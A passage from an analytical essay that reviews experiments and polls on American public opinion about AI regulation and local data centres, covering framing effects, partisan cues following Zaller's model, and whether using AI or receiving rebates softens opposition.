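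The statements changed the reasons people gave more than they changed their answers. The share who mentioned job losses when explaining their view rose by 12.1 percentage points after the pessimistic statement, and the share who gave pro-market arguments rose by 8.3 points after the optimistic one. This is consistent with opinion being a weighted sum of considerations, since a frame brings a consideration to mind for many people but changes the answers of only some of them.

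The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs, while the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. Effects didn't differ significantly by country or political ideology. So the statements brought the two groups' views closer together, at least when they came from a politician with no party.

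The petition results may be more useful to opponents of regulation. The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to say they would sign a petition. The optimistic statement also reduced willingness to sign, but the pessimistic one had no significant effect, so Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicising AI reduces mobilisation is too broad. An industry campaign might therefore discourage signing without winning the argument, if it could persuade enough people that the issue was complicated. However, the drop came from people without well-defined views beforehand, and stated intentions were a poor guide to action here. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, and around 3% did.

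About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any specific policy. With samples of that size, the margin of error on the gap between two groups would be about five points, so the survey could easily have missed a remaining effect of two or three points. But most of the 6.7-point effect had probably disappeared. The events between the two surveys, including Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government, affected all the groups.

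If this is typical, arguments can shift opinion on AI, but it later returns to its earlier level. An opponent of an AI law would have to keep repeating the argument or make it just before the vote. Safety campaigners have the same problem, since the pessimistic statement's larger effect also disappeared. A temporary dip in support is therefore a greater risk to a bill awaiting a vote than to a law that has to last for years, which depends more on the level opinion returns to.

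### Changing beliefs without changing demands

Even a message that changes people's beliefs about AI may have little effect on their views on regulating it. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans recruited through the online platform Prolific. Some read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% in combination with other policies. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, and a control group read nothing. The researchers attributed each text to a scientist for half of its readers and to a news article for the other half, which made almost no difference.

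Everyone then answered on scales from −100 to 100:

| Question | Control group's average | After the positive text | After the negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI affect the environment positively? | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental regulation? | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |

Beliefs moved about five times as far as support for regulation. The positive text had no statistically significant effect on that support, although the paper's abstract lists one as a finding. The negative text's effect was significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned, but would just miss the usual threshold on a two-sided test. After reading the positive text, the average person still clearly favoured stricter rules.

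One explanation is that support for regulating AI companies rests on several considerations, such as distrust of the companies, and not just on the environment. The positive text had a much bigger effect, 15.4 points, on support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling, which was almost exactly its subject. Support for a narrow restriction based on one factual claim would probably be easier to undermine than a general wish for oversight. For example, someone who opposes a data centre only because of its water use has no reason to oppose it if the water problem is solved.

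Brodeur and colleagues measured everything in a single session, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

### Safety against innovation

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), Lundgren and Tallberg tested whether people still choose safety when it competes with another goal. They ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers work out how much each feature mattered.

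Each proposal would strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Governments or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. Everyone first read short texts of similar length on the benefits and the risks.

People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. That gap was about four times as large as the gaps on who should write the rules and whether the rules should be international. It understates the preference for safety because both proposals had the same goal in about 43% of the pairs. When people chose between a safety proposal and an innovation proposal, they must have picked safety about three times in five.

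The preference was similar for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and among people on the left and the right. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and not statistically significant in China. Support for safety over innovation is therefore fairly stable across subjects in the Western countries, but three in five is well below the majorities that polls find for "more regulation" alone. Respondents also didn't have to accept any drawback, such as a slower phone, a lost job or a stronger China, in exchange for safety.

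### Falling behind China

In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered American voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the country's lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority chose stricter rules, even if this might mean ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. A majority also favoured stricter rules in March 2025, in response to a similar question about American companies becoming less competitive globally.

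In that 2025 survey, however, a majority also wanted America to keep its lead and to slow China's AI development. Many voters must hold both views, so in principle reframing could change how much weight they give each. The trade-off question tests this only mildly because voters only had to accept *potentially* losing the lead. A campaign advertisement would treat the loss as certain and describe what China would do with its advantage. Change Research mostly polls for Democratic and progressive clients, which is another reason to look for the same result elsewhere.

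Polling by the Rainey Center, a think tank, is a useful check because it was presented as advice on winning support for data centres. *Data Centers* (2026) reports that 48% of the 1,010 registered voters surveyed in May wanted to put local concerns about electricity and water first, even if companies built more data centres overseas, while 28% wanted to make building at home easier. The question began by warning that companies might otherwise build in other countries, "including China", so the wording favoured the less popular option. The gap had doubled since February, from 10 points to 20. Republicans split evenly, at 39% each, so the China argument may work best as a way of dividing the parties.

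### Changing the alternatives

In a June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between two positions at a time. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. But they preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63% to 17%.

These are large margins, but the wording probably made them larger. It presented the standards as addressing extreme risks, including AI that creates bioweapons or escapes human control, while the alternative put all the responsibility on users. Respondents were choosing between a policy described with its main benefit and one that few politicians would defend in those words. Standards also looked moderate next to a ban. A more realistic alternative would be voluntary testing, or a promise to regulate once the risks are better understood.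 When the Institute compared required review with voluntary review, respondents preferred required review by 65% to 22%, which is better evidence than the 78% to 8% result.

Support for federal oversight varied widely across eight ways of asking about it, from 59% to 78%, but a majority supported it each time.

A question about data centres is more worrying for supporters of strict rules. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose to ban it. When the alternative was a data centre with safeguards, 47% chose the safeguards and support for an identically worded ban fell to 38%. The Institute, which wants safeguards, reads this as evidence that voters oppose data centres without rules rather than all data centres. That seems right, but opponents of a ban could also use a softer rule to defeat it. Offering one reduced support for the ban by 19 points,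 several times the effect of the optimistic speech in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, without having to change anyone's opinion of AI. If the softer rule is weak, voters who wanted a strict one may settle for it without noticing much difference.

### The water argument

The Rainey Center claims a much larger effect for information, reporting that opposition to data centres "crumbles when voters get the facts". It told voters that modern data centres recycle water as car washes do, and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. It then asked whether this changed their view. In response, 37% said it made them more supportive and 6% said less, which the Center reports as a net shift of 31 points.

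The 31-point score doesn't measure a rise in support, because the Center had no control group and asked people to judge for themselves how much a fact had affected them, which they do badly. Matthew Graham and Alexander Coppock showed in 2021 that people asked such questions often report their current attitude instead of how it has changed. In this case, some people may have meant that recycling water is a good thing. All eight of the Center's arguments for data centres, including one about cheap television streaming, had positive scores of 24 to 37 points, and real gains of that size would have made data centres popular by now.

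The Center got a better measure in the same survey by asking one question twice. Early on, 57% of voters said they were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its opportunities. After questions about jobs that included three reassuring arguments, the figure was 59%. Those arguments concerned jobs rather than water, but the result is a reason to distrust self-reported shifts.

Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, used random assignment to test whether putting a data centre's water or electricity use in context changes opinion. YouGov ran their survey of 2,247 registered voters for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in December 2025. Everyone read that a Microsoft data centre in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water in one month to train an AI model, along with about 110 gigawatt hours of electricity. A third also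 read that this much water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. Another third read that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes or a new aluminium smelter. The comparisons made little difference, and more than 60% of every group opposed a data centre in their area.

The two results don't quite contradict each other. The Rainey Center told people that data centres waste little water, whereas Clark and Halsey, the Caltech researchers, only put a large number in context. A comparison with 17 Olympic pools may sound alarming, and one with seven golf courses trivial. Clark and Halsey also showed figures to every group, so they couldn't measure the effect of the figures themselves. But their method could have detected a real effect of the comparisons, while the Rainey Center's couldn't distinguish a real effect from respondents being polite. The evidence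 that facts about water would win people over is therefore weak.

Other sponsors have also found that their own messages work. The polling firm Global Strategy Group surveyed voters for Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy. The firm's report, *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), calls opinion "deeply fluid" and finds voters receptive to data centres that run on wind and solar power. Voters may well be receptive, but sponsors choose which messages to test, and those that hope to persuade voters have an interest in finding them persuadable.

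### One subject, three answers

Polls on local data centres show how much the question alone can matter. Three surveys that began within about three months of each other produced these results:

| Survey | Dates | Sample | Question | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Halsey | December 2025 | Registered voters | A "hyperscale" data centre in the local area, after figures on water and electricity | Over 60% |
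| POLITICO and Public First | January 2026 | Adults | A data centre within three miles of home | 28% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | Adults | New data centres in the area, with a neutral option | 49% |

Rising opposition can't explain the differences between these surveys, because the earliest one found the most opposition. Neutral answers explain part of them. About a third of the POLITICO sample took neither side, whereas Gallup's March poll, which found seven in ten opposed, offered nothing between "somewhat favor" and "somewhat oppose" (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Many people who would have answered "neither" seem to lean towards opposition when they have to choose.

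But neutral answers don't explain the gap between the Caltech and POLITICO surveys, because the gap widens when they are excluded. Over a quarter of the Caltech sample were unsure. Among respondents who took a side, opposition was at least 80% in the Caltech survey and about 43% in the POLITICO survey.

The samples differed too. Registered voters are older on average than all adults, and older people worry more about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those under 35. That could account for a few points. The biggest difference is probably that the Caltech respondents had just read about 11.5 million gallons of water. A month earlier, YouGov had also surveyed 1,000 Americans for Harvard researchers, asking about data centres alongside car factories, warehouses and petrochemical plants. The public was divided,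 according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*. The comparison with petrochemical plants may have made data centres seem less objectionable.

Mentioning AI seems to matter less. Change Research (2026) randomly varied whether its question mentioned AI. Opposition to data centres nationally was 55% when it did and 51% when it didn't. The difference was minimal for data centres in people's own area.

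These gaps haven't closed as people have learned more about data centres. In August 2026, Heatmap Pro put opposition at 75%. *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that a survey that month by Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, found 46% opposed and 26% in favour. Both results show that data centres are unpopular, but they would give a legislator very different ideas of the political danger. A single percentage is therefore little help in judging whether the public would back a moratorium, and changes within one survey series are more informative.

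### Months of argument

Opinion moved far more in Heatmap's polling series, one of the best available, than in any of the experiments. Heatmap asked voters about a nearby data centre four times in a year, using the same wording. In August 2025 they were evenly divided, with about 43% in support and 42% opposed. Opposition rose to 51% by February and about 75% by the following August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). That 33-point rise hasn't faded so far, whereas a three-paragraph speech moved opinion by less than seven points and the effect then disappeared.

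Experiments like these can miss the effects of a long public argument. They usually deliver a message only once, while campaigns repeat theirs. During a public argument, people also talk to their neighbours, see local protests and open their electricity bills, and an experiment that lasts a few minutes leaves out most of these experiences. Heatmap's figures can't separate the effect of such experiences from the effect of arguments.

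People outside experiments also choose what to read. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) noted that policy debates run over time, while most framing research looks at a single moment. In their experiment on health care, participants who could choose their information over several weeks tended to stick with the first frame and reject later ones. In contrast, Chong and Druckman found that framing effects faded when researchers decided what everyone read. If opinion on AI behaves as it did in the health care experiment, whichever side reaches people first could have a lasting advantage.

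Experiments can also exaggerate how far messages move opinion. Battiston and colleagues required people to pass a test on the statement before continuing, which a television advertisement cannot do. Messages also have their largest effects on opinions that are easy to move, and those opinions often move back. However, an argument may seem to have no effect because nearly everyone, including the control group, has already heard it. That could be true of arguments about data centres and water, or about China.

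General support for regulating AI has not yet been tested by an argument like the one over data centres. A better test than any of these AI studies would follow the same people for several months, give them repeated messages from both sides, let them choose what else to read, and ask them about a specific bill shortly before a vote.

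## What happens when party leaders take sides

The invented politician in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues belonged to no party, so readers had only his argument to consider. In a real dispute over an AI law, voters would also learn which side their own party's leaders had taken, and some would decide on that basis alone.

John Zaller extended the theory of mixed considerations to party leaders in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. His model predicts when leaders will move the whole public in one direction and when they will divide it by party.

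### Receive, accept, sample

In Zaller's model, people form opinions in three steps. First, they receive a message, meaning that they come across it and understand it. People who follow politics closely receive many more messages than people who don't. Second, people accept or resist the messages they receive. Resisting takes knowledge as well as inclination. A conservative who doesn't realise that an argument comes from the left, or that it conflicts with her other beliefs, has no particular reason to reject it. Any message she accepts becomes a consideration. Third, when an interviewer asks for her opinion, she samples from her considerations, mostly the recent ones, and answers with their average.

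The first two steps determine which considerations she has to draw on:

chance of absorbing a message = chance of receiving it × chance of accepting it once received

People who pay more attention to politics are always more likely to receive a message, but how attention affects their acceptance of it depends on who is speaking. If leaders of both parties agree, or the speaker is from a person's own party, even attentive people see no sign that they should resist the message. If the speaker is from the other party, attentive people recognise this and resist, while inattentive people often don't notice.

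Zaller's two predictions follow from this. Suppose leaders send out messages about an AI licensing bill, and anyone who absorbs no message, or one from each side, guesses. With invented figures for receiving and accepting messages, the results are:

| Attention to politics | Receives a given message | Accepts it from own side | Accepts it from other side | Support for the bill if all leaders back it | Gap between the parties if leaders split |
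|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 70% | 58% | 2 points |
| Medium | 50% | 80% | 50% | 70% | 15 points |
| High | 90% | 80% | 10% | 86% | 63 points |

When party leaders agree on a policy, voters in both parties are more likely to support it the more closely they follow politics. When leaders split, attentive voters split with them, while inattentive voters in the two parties still give similar answers. In *Public Opinion*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Caughey (2013) calls these the mainstream effect and the polarization effect. He illustrates both with the Vietnam War, on which American opinion moved from the first pattern to the second between 1964 and 1970.

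The change in pattern also produced some of the best evidence for the model. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a review of his own book, Zaller (2012) describes how moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war between 1964 and 1966 while highly informed liberals turned against it. The pro-war message was louder at the time, so moderately informed liberals heard it but mostly missed the newer antiwar one. The split is hard to explain if both groups were thinking the war through for themselves.

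### Followers who change their minds

A single poll can't show whether voters follow leaders or choose leaders they already agree with. Gabriel Lenz, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to separate the two using surveys of the same voters before and after election campaigns in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), the university's summary of his book *Follow the Leader?*, reports that voters who disagreed with their favoured candidate's position adopted it once they learned of it, rather than switching candidates.

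Even concern about a problem can depend on who is in office. Zaller cites political scientist Michael Tesler's figures on the federal budget deficit. In 2007, under George W. Bush, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit very important. In 2011, under Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to do so. The differences were largest among well-informed people, as the model predicts.

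Concern about physical danger can change with a leader's message too. *How Bad is it?*, a study of the coronavirus pandemic, found that Republicans became much less concerned about the virus between April and June 2020. An experiment that June found no further effect from Donald Trump's rhetoric, probably because Republicans had already absorbed it.

Trump is unusually useful for studying how party leaders influence opinion because he has taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. In an experiment published in 2019, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that he supported a policy and others that he opposed it. One version of a question, quoted in BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, said that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour and asked whether people did too. His supporters tended to adopt whichever position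 they were told he held.

Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, repeated the test on 20 issues with 978 people. Weeks earlier, they had asked the same people how much they cared about each issue. A liberal statement from Trump moved Republicans who didn't care about an issue by 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1, and those who cared very much by 0.22. These shifts are equivalent to about 16 and 11 in every 100 people switching from opposition to support. The estimates are imprecise, but people who care about an issue seem somewhat less swayed by a cue that goes against their party's usual ideology.

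After a conservative cue, Republicans who cared very much about an issue moved 0.18 in the conservative direction, while those who didn't care moved only 0.06, which could easily be chance. Opposing new regulation of business is a conventional Republican position, so the Republicans who care most about AI might be the quickest to follow a leader who opposed an AI law.

Leaders also have more influence on opinion about unfamiliar policies. In research reported by the London School of Economics (LSE 2019), people tended to follow their party on proposals such as changing the balance between state sales and income taxes. They couldn't easily tell how this would affect them or whether it was liberal or conservative. They needed less guidance on abortion or unemployment benefits. A licensing system for AI models seems much more like the tax proposal.

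Party cues don't always have large effects on opinions about new technologies. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. People's support for the technology was only about 0.4 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the speaker belonged to their own party rather than the other one.

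### What weakens a cue

A leader's opposition doesn't stop people from listening to arguments. In September 2021, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden. Before giving an opinion, people saw their leader's position, an argument against it, both, or neither. In one example from Rand and Tappin's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy), some Trump voters read that waterboarding rarely produced reliable information, and some of them also learned that Trump had endorsed such techniques.

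*Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) covered 24 issues and 48 arguments. Leaders' positions often moved people more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about as well when people knew their leader disagreed as when they didn't. The two effects added together, so if a leader's opposition lowered support for an AI bill by eight points and a good argument raised it by three, support would fall by five points. *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (Brailey and Kelly, 2024) reanalysed the data and confirmed the findings.

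The experiment was a fairly easy test for the arguments because it gave the leader's position without any reasons for it. In a real campaign, party spokespeople and sympathetic news outlets would supply many reasons.

People rely on cues from party leaders partly because they know little else about a policy. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) found that information about a policy influenced people at least as much as these cues did, but that people rarely have much information. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) found in two large experiments that giving people such information reduced the influence of party cues, whereas getting them to think harder did not.

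That is slightly at odds with the 2023 result, because if two effects simply add up, neither weakens the other. Possibly, an argument against a leader's position can leave people unsure what the policy would do, so they still find the party label useful. A clear description of the policy makes the label less necessary. On this evidence, supporters of an AI law would gain more from explaining what it does than from urging voters to think for themselves.

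Suspicion about leaders' motives may also weaken their influence on public opinion. In *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison (2021) tested how a party's position affected support for proposals to privatise air traffic control and to change state taxes. In his first three experiments, people's support for a proposal rose by about eight percentage points when they learned that their party backed it. It rose by about half as much when they also read that lobbyists and donors had influenced the party. But the reduction wasn't statistically significant in a fourth experiment in September 2020, so it may not be reliable.

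Critics already make this accusation about AI. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, a March 2026 commentary on Schneier on Security, says Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws supported industry lobbyists at consumers' expense. If Robison's main result holds, repeating the accusation could reduce Trump's influence over Republicans, even though deregulation fits their party's reputation.

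People are probably least likely to follow party leaders on an issue if they held strong opinions before the parties took sides. Zaller cites research on abortion by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, which found that people's views in 1982 and 1997 correlated at 0.59, almost as highly as their party loyalty, at 0.63. As the parties moved apart on abortion, well-informed people and women in general were more likely to change party than to change their views. In the Annenberg panel, opinions on AI's impact correlated at 0.64 after only four months. For these opinions to be as stable as those on abortion, that correlation could fall by only 0.05 over the next fifteen years.

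### Trump's name on a data centre

POLITICO and Public First tried two ways of asking about data centres in their January 2026 poll of 2,093 adults. One question asked about a plan to build more of them in the United States. The other asked about a push by Trump to develop AI models by building data centres across the country. Based on figures from E&E News, support was:

| Group | Plan to build more data centres | Trump's push to develop AI by building them |
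|---|---|---|
| People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 | 49% | 28% |
| Undecided midterm voters | 36% | 15% |
| Women | 41% | 26% |
| Men | 58% | 46% |

Among Trump voters, 61% supported the plan without his name on it. E&E News doesn't give a figure for their support when his name was included. With his name attached, support fell by about 13 points across the whole sample and by 21 points among Harris voters and undecided voters, so it must have fallen less, on average, among everyone else.

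The second question added both AI and Trump, so Trump's name can't explain the whole drop. Barry Rabe, an emeritus professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told E&E News that both labels had negative political associations. He thought Trump's were particularly damaging because the largest drops were among Democrats and undecided voters. Change Research's experiment supports his view, since mentioning AI raised opposition to data centres nationally by only four points. If AI had a similar effect in the POLITICO poll, most of the 21-point drop would be due to Trump or to the word "push". This estimate is rough because the polls asked different questions and E&E News doesn't report whether POLITICO assigned its two versions at random.

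*Endorsements vs. information*, a study of COVID-19 vaccination, also found that a leader's support can put off opponents. Trump's endorsement in October 2020 increased support for vaccines among his own side and reduced it among his opponents. Information about how well the vaccines worked had similar effects on everyone, from strong Democrats to strong Republicans.

By promoting AI, Trump may therefore be making Democrats more willing to restrict it. The same reaction could reduce Democrats' support for a restrictive law if he sponsored it.

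### A president and his dissenters

Republican leaders disagree about AI. The Trump administration has promoted it and tried to override state rules, but Senator Josh Hawley calls AI a threat to workers, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has defended states' right to regulate it. Republicans who follow politics will have heard both sides from their own party. Barber and Pope cite a 2020 study by Agadjanian, which found that conflicting messages from within a party weaken the cues voters take from it.

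If Trump's position were the only one that mattered, attentive Republicans should have turned against regulation and attentive Democrats towards it, widening the gap between the parties. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, the share saying government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53% to 58% among Republicans between spring and summer 2026, and from 77% to 80% among Democrats. With about 500 Republicans in each survey, their five-point rise could easily be chance. But there is no sign of Republicans turning against regulation, and the share of Republicans who thought government had done about the right amount fell from 38% to 31%.

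Views of AI companies have changed in a different way. The Washington Times (2026) reports on the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of companies' reputations. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by 2026. Asked about AI itself, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion had become more positive over the past year.

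| Measure | Earlier gap between the parties | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 24 points, spring 2026 | 22 points, summer 2026 |
| Opposes new data centres in the area (Annenberg) | 18 points, spring 2026 | 15 points, summer 2026 |
| OpenAI's reputation (Axios Harris) | 1 point, 2024 | 12 points, 2026 |

Opinion on OpenAI roughly fits Zaller's polarization effect. Opinion on regulation doesn't, because the gap between the parties hardly changed. Supporters of both parties may have moved the same way on regulation, but this isn't a clear case of the mainstream effect because their leaders hadn't agreed. News about AI that reached everyone could have caused such a shift without any influence from party leaders.

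Timing may partly explain the difference between the trends. The Axios Harris figures cover two years and a change of president, while Annenberg's cover four months. Trump issued his order against state AI laws before Annenberg's first survey, so the parties may already have moved apart on regulation by then. On data centres, POLITICO's polls instead show the gap between the parties widening, but Annenberg's result is more convincing because Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people both times.

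Anthropic doesn't fit the theory neatly. In early 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using its products because the company wouldn't allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Yet Republicans and Democrats rated its reputation only one point apart. The dispute may have cancelled out a Republican preference like the one for OpenAI, or most people may not have heard about it. Anthropic was new to the ranking in 2026, so it has no earlier score for comparison.

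The Washington Times also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well. This difference may have little to do with AI. Republicans controlled the federal government at the time, and, as with the budget deficit, people may have been answering partly according to which party was in charge.

Supporters of the two parties seem to disagree more about government than about AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, a gap of five points, compared with 22 points on regulation. A Republican leader who opposed an AI law could therefore appeal to Republicans' existing distrust of regulators without having to convince them that AI was harmless.

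Few people seem to have absorbed the parties' dispute over who should regulate AI. In the spring, months after Trump's order against state laws, only 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans wanted the states to take the lead. Another 28% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans weren't sure.

A proper test of Zaller's model would compare people who follow politics closely with people who don't. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* explains that when party leaders openly disagree, Democrats and Republicans with college degrees tend to differ from each other more than those with less education do. Annenberg asked people how much they had heard about AI, so it could check for a similar pattern. The partisan gap might be growing among the people who pay the most attention even if the overall gap is steady.

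In Germany too, support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) report this in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, which analysed telephone interviews conducted with 1,506 people in June 2023. One survey can't show whether people got those views from their parties.

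### If Republican leaders united

Republican dissent may be partly a response to voters. In his 2012 review, Zaller says his book gave leaders too much credit because they often choose positions by guessing what the public will later punish. John F. Kennedy privately thought the United States couldn't stay in Vietnam, but he feared voters would vote him out if he let it fall to the communists. Polls at the time didn't show such a strong commitment to Vietnam, so Kennedy was responding to latent opinion, the reaction he expected from voters later.

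The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states were more likely to support candidates who would protect children from AI, and less likely to support those who would stop states from regulating it. Such answers are weak evidence of how people will vote, but the possibility that voters would punish them may be enough to make Republican senators cautious about taking a position on AI.

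Suppose Republican leaders overcame these doubts and jointly opposed an AI law. In experiments by Robison and by Barber and Pope, party cues shifted opinion by about 8 to 16 points in most groups. A drop of that size would reduce the share of Republicans who think government has done too little from 58% to between 42% and 50%. Republicans and people who lean towards them make up about two-fifths of adults, so the national figure would fall by only three to six points, from 68% to between 62% and 65%. Most Republicans would probably no longer think government had done too little, and a bill that needed 60 votes in the Senate might then fail even though most Americans still wanted more regulation.

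The real drop could be larger, since a campaign lasts for months and these experiments used a single message. It could also be smaller, because some Republicans have already heard Trump's view and still want more regulation. Democrats might become more supportive in response, but 80% already say that government has done too little, so they have much less room to move. Guisinger and Saunders (2016) argue that the effect of a cue depends on how opinion was distributed beforehand.

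A change in what Republicans tell pollsters might not change how they vote. Lenz found that voters who adopted a leader's position during a campaign gave it little weight when choosing a candidate. A Republican senator who backed an AI law might therefore lose few votes over it, even if most Republicans came to say they opposed it. But lower support for the law in polls would give wavering senators an excuse to vote no.

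Republican leaders would have more reason to unite against regulation if voters came to see it as a Democratic cause. In September 2026, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI among likely voters, 64% of whom wanted government to regulate it. The AP-NORC poll that month found that nearly equal shares of all adults trusted each party on AI, while a larger share trusted neither. Neither party therefore has a clear advantage on the issue, but that can change. Zaller writes that the parties' positions on abortion came from activists who spent years winning influence over nominations, first feminists in the Democratic Party and later religious conservatives in the Republican Party.

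Trump could also change the outcome by turning against the AI industry. His supporters followed him in both directions in Barber and Pope's original experiment, so a majority of Republicans could quickly come to support regulation if he asked them to. Some Democrats might then like the same law less, as they did with the data centres.

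## Whether economic benefits would buy off opposition

People who gain from AI might stop wanting to restrict it. If so, today's majorities for regulation would shrink as the gains spread, even if no party leader or advertiser tried to change anyone's mind.

People could benefit from AI by using the products, by receiving money, or through a stronger national economy. Someone who uses a chatbot every day knows whether it helps, and someone who gets a tax rebate from a data centre developer knows how much they received, but hardly anyone can tell how much of the country's growth comes from AI.

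### How far self-interest usually goes

Political scientists have mostly found that personal gain is a poor predictor of people's views on policy. David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed the research in the early 1990s, defining self-interest as a policy's fairly immediate effect on the material well-being of a person or their family, which excludes the satisfaction of helping others. Self-interest in this sense usually predicted opinion only weakly. Party loyalty and long-held values were much stronger predictors.

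The main exceptions involved large stakes that were easy to see. Homeowners were more likely than renters to support California's property tax revolt of 1978, and smokers were much more hostile than non-smokers to cigarette taxes and smoking bans. Dennis Chong, Jack Citrin and Patricia Conley later found that self-interest also matters more when a question prompts people to think about what they stand to gain or lose.

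Most people's stake in an AI law is small and unclear. Requiring companies to test models before release, for example, might delay a product by a few months, which few users would notice. An offer of $10,000 to accept a data centre gives people a much larger and clearer stake.

### People who use AI

The Annenberg Public Policy Center sorted people by how often they had used AI in the past month. Heavy users had used it many times or almost every day, and light users anywhere from once to a few times. Their answers in summer 2026 were:

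| Answer | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will have a negative effect on jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has done about the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Opposes new data centres in the area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

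Heavy users are far more hopeful about AI in general, but they are as pessimistic as everyone else about jobs. Most of them still want more regulation and oppose local data centres. The eight-point gap between heavy users and non-users on regulation could be due to chance in samples of this size. Even if using AI caused the whole gap and every American became a heavy user, the national share saying there is "too little" regulation would fall only from 68% to 63%.

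These figures compare different people at one moment, so they can't show how using AI changes anyone's opinions. People who like AI are probably more willing to use it, and people who come to dislike it may give it up. Between spring and summer, the share who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, but the survey didn't include a question about why. Heavy users may also have different jobs or more education. Some may use AI only because an employer insists. If they resent it, the comparison would hide some of the goodwill that voluntary use creates. A better test would be to give a randomly chosen group a paid AI subscription for six months and compare their views with those of people who got nothing.

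Using AI also does not obviously conflict with wanting rules for it. Drivers can want crash tests without wanting to give up their cars. A law that took away a popular product would test public support more, because its users would be like smokers facing a smoking ban.

Age provides another rough check on self-interest. In the spring, the Center asked people whether they worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI:

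| Age | Worried about own job or hours | Government has done too little to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 70% |
| 30–49 | 44% | 57% |
| 50–64 | 28% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 8% | 73% |

The age group most worried about its own work was the least likely to say that government had done too little. People over 65, most of whom weren't working, were the most likely to say so. Age groups differ in many other ways, so individual workers who fear for their jobs may still want more regulation than their colleagues do. But this pattern would be odd if job worries were a main source of demand for regulation.

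### The price of a data centre

The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) is the most direct attempt to put a price on opposition. Its researchers surveyed more than 3,200 adults in June. About 65% opposed a data centre in their local area, and fewer than one in five supported one. The researchers asked the 2,642 people who didn't support one to imagine that a technology company would fund a one-time tax rebate for all local residents, and asked how large it would have to be before they would say they supported the data centre.

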